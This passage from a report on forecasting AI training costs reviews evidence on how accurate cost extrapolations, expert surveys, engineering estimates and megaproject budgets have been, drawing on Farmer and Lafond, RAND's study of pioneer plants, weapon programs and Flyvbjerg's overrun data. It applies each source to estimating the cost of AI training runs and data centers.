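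One of the other formulas predicted cost from both time and cumulative production. It fitted past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. They suspected that the extra variable had mostly fitted noise. A forecaster who adds variables to a model of AI costs runs the same risk, because the AI cost record is shorter than most of the records in that comparison.

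Lafond and colleagues ran a similar test on 51 technologies, giving the experience curve the true production figures for every year it had to forecast. Even with this large advantage, it just slightly outperformed the constant yearly decline, which used only past costs. Adding up production over many years smooths out booms and slumps, so cumulative production usually grew at a nearly steady rate and contained little extra information. A real forecaster would have to predict production too, and errors in that prediction could easily erase the small gain in accuracy.

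Their estimates also show how much technologies differ:

| Technology | Years of data | Yearly change in cost | Yearly growth of cumulative production | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard disks | 19 | −45% | 84% | 47% |
| Transistors | 38 | −39% | 79% | 44% |
| DRAM memory | 37 | −36% | 89% | 38% |
| Solar modules | 41 | −11% | 37% | 23% |
| Primary aluminum | 39 | −2% | 10% | 13% |
| Wind turbines | 19 | −4% | 43% | 5% |

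Early studies made a learning rate of 20% seem normal. Lafond and colleagues think this was almost certainly because the sample was biased. Someone who assumed 20% for wind turbines would have expected costs to fall about four times as much per doubling as they did.

### How errors grow with the horizon

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how wrong a forecast of constant yearly decline should be. They treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with a drift:

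ln(cost next year) = ln(cost this year) + μ + shock

Here μ is the average yearly change, and the shocks are random with standard deviation K. Each shock is permanent, because the next year's change is added to the cost that results. By contrast, the regression on AI training costs treats each model's distance from the line as temporary.

The forecaster estimates μ as the average of the last m yearly changes and applies it for τ years, starting from the latest cost. The forecast error then has two parts:

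Error = τ × (true μ − estimated μ) + sum of τ future shocks

The variances of independent errors add, so the future shocks contribute τK². An average of m changes has a variance of K²/m. Multiplying an error by τ multiplies its variance by τ², so the mistake about μ contributes τ²K²/m. Together they give:

Error variance = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

A longer record reduces the second term but not the first. The two are equal when the forecast reaches as far ahead as the data go back. In longer forecasts, most of the error comes from misjudging the trend.

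For solar modules, 33 yearly changes gave a μ of −0.10 and a K of 0.15. For a forecast from 2013 to 2030, τ is 17 and the bracket is 17 + 8.8 = 25.8, so the standard deviation is 0.15 × √25.8 = 0.76. With only five yearly changes, the bracket would be 74.8, nearly three times as large.

Real errors were larger than this formula implies, because years of fast or slow progress tend to come in runs. Farmer and Lafond's correction for such runs nearly doubles the variance, which raises the standard deviation for solar to 1.03. The median forecast for 2030 is $0.82 × e^(−1.7), or $0.15 per watt, and the 90% range runs from about $0.03 to $0.82. The forecast therefore implies a 5% chance that modules would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013, despite more than three decades of steady decline.

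To test the formula, Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, each based on five yearly cost changes and reaching up to 20 years ahead. With the correction, errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts. They chose the size of the correction to fit these same errors, so the test wasn't fully independent, but a single value had to fit all 20 horizons. Longer records, of up to 16 yearly changes, reduced the errors by about the expected amount, which would be unlikely if trends changed often. At horizons beyond 11 years, costs tended to fall somewhat more slowly than forecast.

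Farmer and Lafond also found that technologies that improve faster do so more erratically. A technology whose cost falls 0.1 log points faster each year has, on average, a K about 0.08 higher. Computer hardware, whose cost falls faster than aluminum's, is therefore harder to forecast.

These results are good evidence that extrapolating a unit cost works and that a forecaster can know roughly how far to trust the result. However, all three studies come from one research group, were co-written by J. Doyne Farmer, and share much of their data, so they are closer to one large test than to three separate ones.

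### Technologies that did not get cheaper

Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and used each one's full history to drop 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, among them crude oil, corn and nuclear electricity. A forecaster partway through that history wouldn't have known which technologies would be dropped, so the published errors are probably smaller than a forecaster without that knowledge should expect.

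The rest of the sample favors successes too. Lafond and colleagues took most of their data from published experience curves, and warn that this probably biases the sample strongly. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (2022), Way, Ives and colleagues think the vast majority of technologies have stayed at roughly the same cost after inflation. Carbon capture, which oil companies have used commercially for 50 years, hasn't become cheaper.

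In Farmer and Lafond's data, the cost of electricity from new US nuclear plants rose by a factor of two or three over several decades. For much of that time, expert forecasts of US nuclear costs were too low by about a factor of three. Extrapolating from actual costs would have predicted further increases, so nuclear power is weak evidence against extrapolation, but it is much stronger evidence against assuming that a new technology will have the same learning rate as successful older ones.

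Nuclear power also shows that trend extrapolation needs past data. When the first commercial nuclear plant opened in 1956, forecasters had no cost record to extend, so they had to rely on engineers' estimates or on analogies with other kinds of power plant. AI developers face a smaller version of this problem whenever they adopt a new kind of training, because the old trend contains no information about its cost.

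### Experts against fitted curves

*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compares expert and model forecasts from various earlier years with actual costs in 2019. The expert forecasts came from structured surveys in which experts gave ranges for future costs. The model forecasts came from four statistical models, which projected costs from how they had previously changed with either time or cumulative deployment. According to CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?*, the six technologies were nuclear electricity, solar modules, onshore wind, offshore wind and two kinds of electrolyzer, a device that makes hydrogen from water.

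The models' median forecasts were closer to the actual cost than the experts' for five of the six technologies, and the models' ranges contained it much more often. Experts' ranges tended to be too narrow. But nearly all the forecasts erred in the same direction, with medians that were too high for five of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues suspect that new climate policies and market forces had sped up progress across the whole energy sector, a change not reflected in past data or expert opinion.

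CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* cautions against concluding that models usually beat experts. It covers only six technologies, whose costs are related, and no forecast looked more than ten years ahead. Most of these costs fell quickly during the decade studied, so any method that allowed for large declines would have done well.

Expert forecasts and experience curves both failed for wind power. Wiser, Jenni and colleagues (2016) surveyed 163 of the world's leading wind experts in *Expert elicitation survey on future wind energy costs*, and costs then fell much faster than most of them had expected. When researchers repeated the survey in 2020, experts expected costs in 2050 to be half of what the earlier group had predicted, according to *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs*. An experience curve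 based on the long-term learning rate would also have underestimated the fall. Berkeley Lab's *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions* put the learning rate for onshore wind over the preceding five years at 35–46%, two to four times the long-term rate.

One reason experts are too cautious may be fear of ridicule. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz that experts risk being laughed at if they predict that a cost will fall 80% in ten years, even though the cost of solar power did. That pressure doesn't affect a statistical fit, although it may affect the person who chooses the data. Someone whose trend line implies that AI training runs will cost hundreds of billions of dollars faces the same temptation to lower the number to something that sounds reasonable.

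Experts may be more useful when forecasters ask them about a technology's design rather than its future cost. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (Sievert and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for technologies with too little history for an experience curve. The researchers asked experts how complex each component's design was and how much it had to be customized for each project. They then matched the answers to the learning rates of past technologies with similar features. On solar, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83–100%. Wide ranges make overlap easier, so this is only modest support for the method, but it is sensible to ask experts about design and take learning rates from past technologies. An engineer who has built AI clusters can probably judge whether a new cooling system is a standard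 product or a custom one much better than they can predict what it will cost in 2030.

### Solar projections and their floors

Large computer models of energy and the economy did worse than the experience curve on its own. Way and colleagues examined 2,905 projections, by nine modeling teams, of how fast the cost of building solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projections averaged 2.6% a year and none reached 6%, but the cost fell 15% a year. After ten years, the average projection would put the cost at 77% of its starting level, nearly four times the actual 20%.

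Models of this kind often contain an experience curve. Their builders also add floors, below which a cost can't fall, and limits on how fast a technology can spread. Without such restrictions, building more solar in the model may make it cheaper, which justifies building still more, until the modeled rate of installation is impossible. Some restriction is needed, but modelers had little evidence for the ones they chose, and the real cost of solar has repeatedly fallen below the floors. A plain experience-curve forecast published in 2010 was far more accurate than these models.

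The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the modelers call their results projections rather than forecasts. They also did better with mature technologies such as fossil fuels, and Way and colleagues could see how solar had turned out before they chose it as an example. Still, *Clean technology cost projections* reports that many projections for solar and batteries remain too pessimistic.

AI forecasters impose similar limits, and the solar record is a reason to check the evidence for each one. The nine-month limit on run length at least follows from measurable rates of progress, whereas the ceiling of 1% of GDP is a round number with little evidence behind it.

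### Engineering models of batteries and power plants

An engineering model is a bottom-up estimate of a manufactured product's cost. For a battery, the engineer prices the materials and manufacturing steps for each component, then changes those inputs to reflect expected advances in technology.

Mauler, Duffner and colleagues (2021), in *Battery cost forecasting*, searched more than 2,000 publications and found 53 with original forecasts. These used engineering models, experience curves, expert surveys or averages of earlier forecasts. Their predictions for the cost of a lithium-ion pack in 2030 ranged from below $100 to above $400 per kilowatt-hour. Mauler and colleagues also combined 360 estimates into one path, which reached about $70 per kilowatt-hour in 2050.

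Prices fell much sooner than that. According to BloombergNEF's *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour* (2025), the average pack cost $108 in 2025, which is already close to the lowest forecasts for 2030. ESS News reports that packs for grid and other stationary storage cost $70. That is 25 years ahead of the combined path. The comparison is loose, because Mauler and colleagues favored estimates for electric cars and mixed costs with prices. The path also averages all four methods, so its error can't be attributed to the engineers in particular.

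An engineering model can get the cost of every component right and still misjudge the price, because it estimates only what a product costs to make. According to BloombergNEF, battery pack prices fell 8% in 2025 even though battery metals became more expensive, partly because manufacturers had built too many factories and were competing fiercely. Mauler and colleagues note that companies may sell batteries below cost to gain market share. AI chips sell for more than they cost to make, since buyers also pay for Nvidia's profit.

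Extrapolations of battery prices depend on which years are used to fit the trend. Colin McKerracher, of BloombergNEF, puts the average pack price at $1,474 in 2010, which implies a fall of about 16% a year since then. Extending that rate from 2025 gives $45 in 2030, while extending the latest year's 8% gives $71. By Farmer and Lafond's formula, the longer record is the better basis for a forecast, provided the underlying trend hasn't changed. An engineer who knows how much cheaper a cell could still become may be able to judge whether the trend has changed.

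A breakdown into components helps most here, because it can show why a cost has been falling and how much further it could fall. Farmer and Lafond describe a study in which McNerney and colleagues did this for coal-fired electricity. Building the plant makes up about 40% of the cost and fuel another 40%. Plants became cheaper for most of the twentieth century, but that trend reversed around 1980, and the price of coal has shown no long-term trend in 150 years. Even if plants cost nothing, about 60% of the total would remain. A typical plant converts about a third of coal's energy into electricity, and doubling that efficiency, which would be very hard, would only halve the fuel cost.

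The result is a floor, like those in the solar models, but it is based on a century and a half of price data. It is also specific enough that if coal unexpectedly became much cheaper, everyone could see which assumption had failed.

Examining components can also show that the trend in total cost is about to change. Suppose that modules make up half the cost of a solar power system and become 10% cheaper every year, while the other half, such as wiring and installation, stays the same. The total falls 5% in the first year but only 2.6% in the eleventh, because by then modules are a much smaller share of the cost. Extrapolating from the early years would therefore produce cost forecasts that are too low.

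When a total is rising, its fastest-growing part becomes a larger share of it, and growth speeds up. If pretraining made up 90% of the cost of an AI training run and doubled every year, while reinforcement learning made up 10% and grew fivefold, the total would grow 2.3-fold in the first year and 3.2-fold in the third. These rates are illustrative, but an estimator who knew the size and growth rate of each part could foresee an acceleration that doesn't yet appear in the history of the total.

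This insight requires the forecaster to make extra choices. *The structure of technological learning*, a 2026 study of electrolyzers, shows that projections can differ substantially even when they use the same learning rate. The result depends on whether the modeler assumes that producing one component or design, or producing in one region, also lowers costs for the others.

### From a unit price to a training bill

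Everything in the back-tests is the price of one unit, such as a watt of solar capacity or a ton of aluminum. A training bill is a price multiplied by a quantity, and the developer chooses the quantity:

Growth of the bill = growth of the unit price × growth of the quantity

When a technology's unit price falls, total spending on it can rise, fall or stay flat. Solar module prices fell 11% a year in Lafond and colleagues' data, but annual production rose 37% a year, so spending on modules grew about 21% a year. For hard disks, the fall in price almost exactly offset the rise in production, so spending barely changed.

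Forecasting the cost of AI training depends more on predicting how much compute the largest runs will use than on predicting chip prices. Compute in these runs has been growing four- to fivefold a year, while a dollar buys about 40% more computation each year. Suppose a forecaster assumes that compute will grow 4.5-fold a year and price-performance will improve by 40%. If price-performance improves by only 20% a year, a run four years from now will cost 1.9 times as much as forecast. If compute grows only threefold a year, the run will cost a fifth as much as forecast.

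The quantity of a technology produced or adopted also seems harder to extrapolate than its cost. Farmer and Lafond's early work on production suggested that production departs from a steady exponential trend more often than cost does. In about two-thirds of the technologies that Lafond and colleagues studied, production growth varied more from year to year than the change in cost did. *Probabilities of reaching required diffusion of granular energy technologies in European countries* explains that the spread of products such as home solar panels and heat pumps is especially hard to project, partly because it depends on non-technical conditions that differ between countries.

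The cost of solar systems fell faster than its long-term trend through 2020, but the amount of energy solar supplies is far below what its past growth implied. In 2015, Farmer and Lafond noted that simply extending that growth would have solar supplying 20% of the world's energy by 2027, and it is nowhere near that level. The size of the largest AI training run may be even harder to extrapolate, because it depends on the plans of a handful of companies, whereas solar growth is the sum of millions of purchases, which average out to some extent.

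The back-tests are also hard to apply to total training cost because Nagy and colleagues included a technology only if its unit kept the same function over time. A floating-point operation meets that standard reasonably well, but the most expensive AI model of the year doesn't, because developers build something different each time. The evidence from other technologies therefore supports extrapolating the price of computation, which a bottom-up forecaster needs as an input, much more strongly than it supports extrapolating total training cost.

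Even for the price of computation, the likely error is large. Yearly shocks to the costs of transistors, hard disks and DRAM had standard deviations between 0.24 and 0.38. If the figure for AI chips is 0.3, a four-year forecast based on 15 years of data, and corrected for runs of good and bad years, has a 90% range of about a factor of four in either direction. A forecast that a dollar will buy 3.8 times as much computation in four years would therefore have a range from no improvement to a 16-fold gain. Epoch AI's growth rates gave a range of 3.4 to 7.6, which leaves out future shocks. AI chips may prove steadier than older hardware, but the memory shortage of 2026 is the kind of shock that the formula allows for.

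Unlike a trend in time, the experience curve links price to quantity. Total AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the past year. If that is a fair stand-in for growth in cumulative production, and the price of computation falls 29% a year (equivalent to 40% more computation per dollar), the learning rate is about 22% per doubling, close to solar's. If investors then lose enthusiasm and capacity grows only 1.5-fold a year, the price would fall 13% a year under the experience curve, but still 29% under the trend in time. After four years, the experience curve implies a price per operation more than twice as high as the trend does.

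The back-tests can't show which forecast is better. Nagy and colleagues point out that the two formulas differ much only when production stops growing exponentially, and that their database has too few technologies where this happened. The curve also doesn't prove that production causes the savings, because lower prices increase sales, and AI chips benefit from research and factories that serve phones and ordinary computers. A bottom-up forecaster who expects AI spending to slow should probably assume that costs will fall at a rate between the two that the formulas predict. A forecast that ignored the slowdown would then overestimate how much computation developers buy and underestimate what they pay for each operation, and these errors would partly cancel.

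## How accurate engineers' cost estimates have been

Chemical companies and armed forces were estimating the costs of large, unfamiliar projects long before anyone trained a language model. They often recorded the final costs too, so researchers can measure how far off the estimates were and identify what the worst ones had in common.

### Estimating methods and accuracy classes

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending, compares three methods in its guide to cost estimating. An estimate by analogy starts with the cost of a similar finished project and adjusts it for known differences. A parametric estimate uses a formula fitted to many past projects, such as one that relates a plant's cost to its capacity. An engineering build-up is a detailed bottom-up estimate.

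In these terms, a cost trend is a parametric estimate whose only input is the date, and multiplying chip-hours by a price is a build-up with very few items. Engineers usually begin with formulas and ratios and turn to detailed build-ups later, because they can't get quotes for equipment that nobody has specified yet.

AACE International, a professional association of cost engineers, sorts estimates into five classes by how complete the design is. *Cost Estimate Classification System* (Christensen and Dysert, 2011) applies the scheme to process plants such as refineries. Class 5 covers early ideas, and EPCLand, an engineering website, gives its expected accuracy as −50% to +100%. Class 1 covers finished designs, and the City of Winnipeg's *Cost Estimate Classification*, which follows AACE's scheme, gives its expected accuracy as −10% to +15%. A $100 million estimate therefore allows for a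 final cost of $50 million to $200 million in Class 5, but only $90 million to $115 million in Class 1.

### RAND's study of pioneer plants

In the 1970s, the estimated cost of making synthetic fuels from coal and oil shale kept rising, even after adjusting for inflation. The US Department of Energy paid the research institute RAND to find out why estimates for new kinds of plant were so poor. Too few synthetic fuel plants existed to study, so *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants* (Merrow, Phillips and Myers, 1981) used data on 44 broadly similar chemical, oil and mineral plants in the United States and Canada, most of which used some new technology.

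The cost analysis covers 106 estimates for 40 of the plants. Merrow and colleagues converted all costs to constant dollars and removed the effects of wrong inflation forecasts, later regulations, strikes, bad weather and changes in a plant's planned output. What remained was error in the estimates themselves:

| Stage of the estimate | Number | Range engineers expected (% of actual cost) | Average estimate (% of actual cost) | Overrun implied by the average |
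|---|---|---|---|---|
| During research | 7 | 60–140 | 49 | 104% |
| Between research and the preliminary estimate | 18 | 70–130 | 62 | 61% |
| Preliminary, with basic layout defined | 30 | 80–120 | 78 | 28% |
| Budget, with at least 30% of engineering done | 27 | 90–110 | 83 | 20% |
| Final, with engineering nearly complete | 24 | 95–105 | 93 | 8% |

Engineers expected their errors to be symmetrical, but their average estimate was too low at every stage. The companies often blamed inflation, regulation or bad luck. These factors and changes in planned output explained only about a quarter of the total underestimate.

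Merrow and colleagues suggest several reasons why missing information makes estimates too low, not just less precise. Estimators leave out items they don't yet know the plant will need. They price a hypothetical site, which tends to be cheaper than any real one. When designers discover a problem, such as a fluid that corrodes the pipes, the solution nearly always requires more equipment or more expensive materials.

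Merrow and colleagues argue that a careful, time-consuming estimate of a poorly understood plant is no more reliable than a quick one, but that managers are more likely to trust the careful one. The same is probably true of a 200-row spreadsheet estimating the cost of a training run in 2031.

### Correcting an early estimate

Two properties of a project predicted most of the error. One was the share of the estimated cost that went to technology unproven in commercial use. The other was project definition, which combines the progress of the engineering with how much the estimator knew about the actual site. Merrow and colleagues put these and three smaller factors into a regression:

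Estimated cost ÷ actual cost = 1.122 − 0.00297N − 0.0213I − 0.0114C + 0.00111D − kP

- N is the percentage of the estimated cost in unproven technology.
- I rates problems with impurities during development, from 0 to 5.
- C is the number of linked process steps.
- D is the percentage of three easily forgotten items, such as land, that the estimate includes.
- P is project definition, from 2 (fully defined) to 8 (undefined).
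- k is 0.0401 for a process proven at or near commercial scale and 0.0636 for one still in research.

Suppose engineers estimate that a plant will cost $100 million while its process is still in research. Half the cost is in unproven technology, the impurity rating is 3, the plant has six steps, the estimate includes one of the three items, and project definition is 7. The formula gives

1.122 − 0.149 − 0.064 − 0.068 + 0.037 − 0.445 = 0.43

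The estimate is probably about 43% of the final cost, so the corrected figure is $100 million ÷ 0.43, or roughly $230 million. The regression's standard error is 0.083, which gives a range of about $190 million to $290 million.

Two years later, the company has proved the process in a large pilot plant and done most of the engineering, so P is 3 and the lower value of k applies. With everything else unchanged, the ratio rises to 0.76. If the plant will really cost $230 million, the engineers' new estimate should be about $175 million. Managers will see this as a 75% increase, although the expected final cost hasn't changed.

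The formula explains 83% of the variation in the ratio, and its prediction was within ten percentage points for 83% of the estimates. It would do worse on new plants, because Merrow and colleagues chose the variables after trying many others on the same data, and the 106 estimates aren't independent, since several often come from one plant. The impurity rating also describes problems that engineers encountered during development, some of which an early forecaster would have to guess. Merrow and colleagues advise companies to fit a similar equation to their own past projects instead of copying the coefficients.

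The broader finding is better supported. In *A Review of Cost Estimation in New Technologies*, Merrow, Chapel and Worthing (1979) had already found that poor definition of the project, changes to it and technical novelty were the main sources of error in estimates for several types of system, including weapons and large construction projects.

New plants also often produced less than they were designed to. Of 43 plants with production records, 22 failed to reach 85% of their design capacity in the second six months after start-up, and plants with more new process steps tended to do worse. A plant that runs at half its capacity has nearly twice the capital cost per ton. Low utilization raises the cost of an AI training run in the same way, so a forecaster who assumes a new cluster will match a mature one's utilization is likely to underestimate the cost.

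### Whether the published classes match the errors

The plant data allow a rough test of AACE's ranges. If the errors are normally distributed, about three-quarters of the final estimates would fall within the Class 1 range of −10% to +15%. Only about half of the research-stage estimates would fall within the much wider Class 5 range, and nearly all the rest would be overruns of more than 100%. The Class 1 range therefore looks roughly right even for novel plants, but the Class 5 range looks too optimistic for them. The Class 5 result is based on only seven estimates, and estimates for conventional plants would probably be more accurate.

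Whether three-quarters is good enough depends on what share of estimates the range is meant to contain. Merrow and colleagues found that some writers expected every estimate to fall within the stated range, while others expected 95%, 90% or 80%. Rothwell's *Cost Contingency as the Standard Deviation of the Cost Estimate* shows how to convert a range into a standard deviation for a given confidence level. A range of ±10% implies a standard deviation of 7.8% at 80% confidence and 5.1% at 95%.

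Rothwell also finds that current guidelines are consistent with adding a contingency, an allowance for the unforeseen, equal to one standard deviation. For an early estimate with a range of ±40% at 80% confidence, this is 31%. The average estimate from the plants' research stage needed an extra 104% to match the actual cost, even though companies commonly added larger contingencies for pioneer plants. A contingency based on the expected spread is too small to correct estimates that average about half the actual cost.

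In *Estimate Accuracy* (2012), John Hollmann, a cost engineer who contributed to AACE's classification document, compares more than 50 years of research on actual errors with what managers commonly expect, and calls those expectations unrealistic. Hollmann criticizes managers more than the classes, and recommends AACE's own risk-analysis methods as a remedy. However, some of the published ranges began as conventions. When Hollmann, Bali and colleagues (2014) collected costs from 24 Canadian hydropower projects to check AACE's accuracy curves for that industry, they described the curves as "theoretical".

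A class label therefore describes how complete a design is, but a forecaster should base the likely error on how far finished projects missed their estimates. Anyone who labels a 2030 training estimate "Class 5, −50% to +100%" is using a range that was too narrow for novel chemical plants.

### Weapon programs

US weapon programs are a larger and more recent body of evidence. RAND's *Historical Cost Growth of Completed Weapon System Programs*, a 2006 study led by Mark Arena, found that cost estimates were systematically too low. The average program cost 46% more than its estimate at milestone B, the point at which the Defense Department approves development, according to DefenceTalk's *Is Weapon System Cost Growth Increasing?* (2007), which reprints a RAND summary. Calcutt's *Cost Growth in DoD Major Programs* (1993) put average growth from the estimate before full-scale development at 20–30%,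 and reported that other studies had found 20–50%.

Cost estimates for weapons also become more accurate as a program advances. Merrow and colleagues describe a 1965 study in which Robert Summers explained much of the error by how much technical advance a program required, how long its development took, and how far along the program was when the estimate was made.

Decades of reform haven't clearly removed the bias. Younossi, Arena and colleagues (2007), in *Is Weapon System Cost Growth Increasing?*, compared growth in development costs over three decades and found no significant improvement. Jones, White and colleagues (2023), in *Schedule and Cost Estimations Through the Decades*, extended the comparison to the 2010s by dividing each program's latest reported cost by its estimate at milestone B:

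| Decade of milestone B | Programs | Mean ratio | Median ratio | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970s | 29 | 2.83 | 1.44 | 3.62 |
| 1980s | 45 | 1.54 | 0.98 | 2.11 |
| 1990s | 37 | 1.66 | 1.26 | 1.17 |
| 2000s | 42 | 1.33 | 1.12 | 0.71 |
| 2010s | 29 | 1.14 | 1.02 | 0.37 |

The fall in typical growth wasn't statistically significant at the usual 5% level, but the fall in the spread clearly was. Jones and colleagues think that estimators or their methods may be improving. Part of the change is probably because programs from the 2010s have had less time for their costs to grow, although the study left out any that were less than five years past milestone B and not yet in service. It also left out canceled programs, which may have had some of the worst estimates.

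The means are well above the medians because a few programs had enormous overruns. Someone budgeting for many projects needs the mean, since their total will include the occasional very large overrun, while the median better describes a single typical project.

These ratios also mix estimating errors with decisions about how much to buy. The Navy originally planned to buy 14 Arleigh Burke destroyers and now plans 95, so Jones and colleagues dropped that program from the comparison. The Air Force cut its order for an upgrade to C-130 transport aircraft from 519 aircraft to nine, and the cost per aircraft rose from $7 million to $255 million because the development cost was spread over so few.

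### Independent estimates and cross-checks

People who want a project approved have a reason to estimate low. Plant owners told Merrow and colleagues that they distrusted estimates from developers trying to sell their new processes and usually redid them before making decisions. Merrow and colleagues expected estimates to be more accurate at companies where someone outside the group promoting a project checked them.

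Merrow and colleagues' final equation explains 83% of the variation without any measure of who made or checked an estimate. That leaves fairly little for the estimator's independence to explain, at least in private companies, where they expected less deliberate underestimation than in government programs. An independent estimator has no stake in whether a project is approved, but works from the same incomplete design. For a pioneer plant still at the research stage, an independent estimate would probably also have been far too low, unless it was corrected using data from past projects.

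Independent estimates may matter more for weapons. RAND's researchers list overoptimism, weak incentives to control costs, technical surprises and changing requirements among the causes of overruns. An outside team can correct for optimism, but it can't predict that the military will later change its requirements for an aircraft.

In *Best Practices Related to Developing and Maintaining a Reliable Cost Estimate*, GAO asks agencies to document an estimate well enough for an analyst who doesn't know the program to reproduce it, and to update it as actual costs come in. It also tells them to check the largest cost elements with a second method and compare the total with an outside group's estimate. The second method is most informative when it uses different data. The two matching prices for Grok 4 were a weak cross-check because both used the same chip-hours.

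In AI, the independent estimators are mostly research groups such as Epoch AI. They have little reason to understate a developer's costs, but they lack the developer's inside information. A developer's own estimate should usually be more accurate than a promoter's or an outsider's if it is checked by staff who have no stake in the project's approval.

### Installed clusters and future chips

A training run on a cluster that already works resembles a plant whose engineering is nearly complete, because the developer knows what the chips cost, has a power supply and has measured utilization on similar models. If estimates for such runs are as accurate as those for such plants have been, a bottom-up estimate should be about 7% too low on average, and an overrun of more than 25% should be rare.

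A training run on chips three generations away is much closer to a pioneer plant that is still at the research stage. Nobody has a price for the chips, and the developer may not have chosen a site or a training method. Estimates for plants at that stage averaged half the final cost. Applying the same correction to the $31 billion to $124 billion calculated earlier for a run at the 2030 power limits would give roughly $63 billion to $250 billion. Nobody has measured the correction for AI, so this range only illustrates how large the error could be.

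The error may be smaller for AI training clusters because they consist mostly of mass-produced chips at prices fixed by contract, whereas engineers design much of a chemical plant for one site. Chip prices can also turn out lower than expected, while redesigning a plant almost always makes it more expensive.

However, familiar hardware doesn't guarantee a mature process. For Reflection AI's Beam, an estimate based on utilization during smooth periods would have predicted only 63% of the chip-hours, making it about as inaccurate as the second-earliest group of plant estimates. Much of that gap came from crashes and slow recoveries, which are the equivalent of a new plant's start-up problems. A developer trying reinforcement learning at ten times its previous scale should budget for that work as unproven technology, even if every chip is already running.

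An AI developer whose training run is becoming too expensive can stop early and release a weaker model. Plant builders mostly lack this option, because a half-finished refinery produces nothing. The run may then cost what the company budgeted, even though the estimate for the original plan was far too low. Merrow and colleagues dealt with this problem by adjusting estimates to the plant that the company built. Anyone checking an AI forecast needs to adjust it to the training compute the developer used, because a $1 billion estimate for 10^27 operations was too low if the developer spent $1 billion and completed only half of them.

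## Megaproject overruns and what they imply for AI data centers

The largest AI training runs need campuses that cost tens of billions of dollars to build and equip, which puts them among the world's most expensive construction projects. The planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg has spent decades comparing the budgets of megaprojects with their final costs. His data could help correct a bottom-up estimate for a data center if data centers are similar enough to the projects he studied.

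### Overruns by type of project

Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002), in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, compared the budgets and actual construction costs of 258 roads, railways, bridges and tunnels in 20 countries. They used the budget at the time of the decision to build and adjusted for inflation. Costs exceeded the budget in 86% of the projects, and the average project cost 28% more than planned. Budgets hadn't become more accurate in 70 years.

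Flyvbjerg and Dan Gardner's 2023 book *How Big Things Get Done* draws on a much larger database, which covers 16,000 projects according to the Lowy Institute's *Why big projects fail*. strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?* reports that 91.5% of them went over budget, over schedule or both. The book is also the source of the averages for nuclear power, given in energyskeptic's *Why large projects fail. Especially Renewable Energy*, and for IT, wind and solar, given in *The sobering reality of project cost overruns* on Lewis Lin's website. The rail figures come from Flyvbjerg's transport studies.

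| Project type | Average overrun | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 120% | 97% of plants went over budget, and overruns can pass 500% |
| IT | 73% | 18% of projects were more than 50% over, by 447% on average |
| Rail | 45% | 10% of projects were more than 68% over |
| Wind power | 13% | Very large overruns are rare |
| Solar power | 1% | Very large overruns are rare |

### Why the average is a poor guide

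In the IT row, the worst 18% of projects add 0.18 × 447, or about 80 percentage points, to the average overrun. Since that average is only 73%, the other 82% of projects must have finished about 9% under budget on average. Adding 73% to every IT budget would therefore give most projects far too much money and the worst ones far too little.

A distribution has a fat tail when extreme outcomes are much more common than in a bell curve. Budzier and Flyvbjerg (2013), in *Overspend?*, calculated that if the tail were thin, nearly 99 out of 100 public IT projects would finish between 30% under and 25% over budget. In their data, the typical project had no overrun, but 18% were more than 25% over budget.

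Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022), in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overrun*, studied 5,392 IT projects and found that overruns follow a power law. In its simplest form:

Share of projects with an overrun above x = share above 50% × (50% ÷ x)^α

A smaller α means a fatter tail. Percival's *When IT projects go wild* reports an α of 0.92 for IT. If that value applies to all overruns above 50%, 18% of projects exceed 50%, about 9.5% exceed 100%, 5% exceed 200% and 2.7% exceed 400%. Each doubling of the overrun cuts the number of projects that exceed it by slightly less than half, so the rare large overruns contribute at least as much to the average as the common small ones.

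When α is 1 or less, the average of the fitted curve is infinite. *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 types of project and found an infinite average only for IT. Real overruns are finite because someone eventually cancels the project, but a sample's average will tend to rise as researchers add projects and find worse overruns. This may explain why *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2011) found an average overrun of 27% in 1,471 IT projects, compared with 73% in the later database, though the samples may also differ in other ways.

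### Reference class forecasting

Flyvbjerg's remedy is to correct a budget by the record of similar projects. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, sets out three steps:

1. Choose a class of finished projects, broad enough for statistics but narrow enough to be comparable.
2. Sort their overruns from smallest to largest to get a distribution.
3. Decide what risk of an overrun is acceptable, read off the matching percentile, and raise the estimate by that percentage, called the uplift.

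Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi calculated uplifts this way for the UK Department for Transport, which adopted them in 2004. The hydropower figures come from the *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019), which concerns a Canadian dam.

| Accepted risk of an overrun | Roads | Rail | Bridges and tunnels | Hydropower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15% | 40% | 23% | Just under 40% |
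| 20% | 32% | 57% | 55% | 104% |

The first recorded use was on a planned tram line in Edinburgh. The promoter estimated a base cost of £255 million and added 25% for contingencies and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. Reviewers for the Scottish Parliament applied the rail uplifts to the base cost instead. Multiplying it by 1.40 gave £357 million for an even chance of staying within budget, and multiplying it by 1.57 gave £400 million for an 80% chance. The reviewers warned that both figures were probably too low, because the uplifts were meant for a later stage of planning.

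Another version pulls the forecaster's own estimate toward the average of the class:

Corrected estimate = class average + r × (own estimate − class average)

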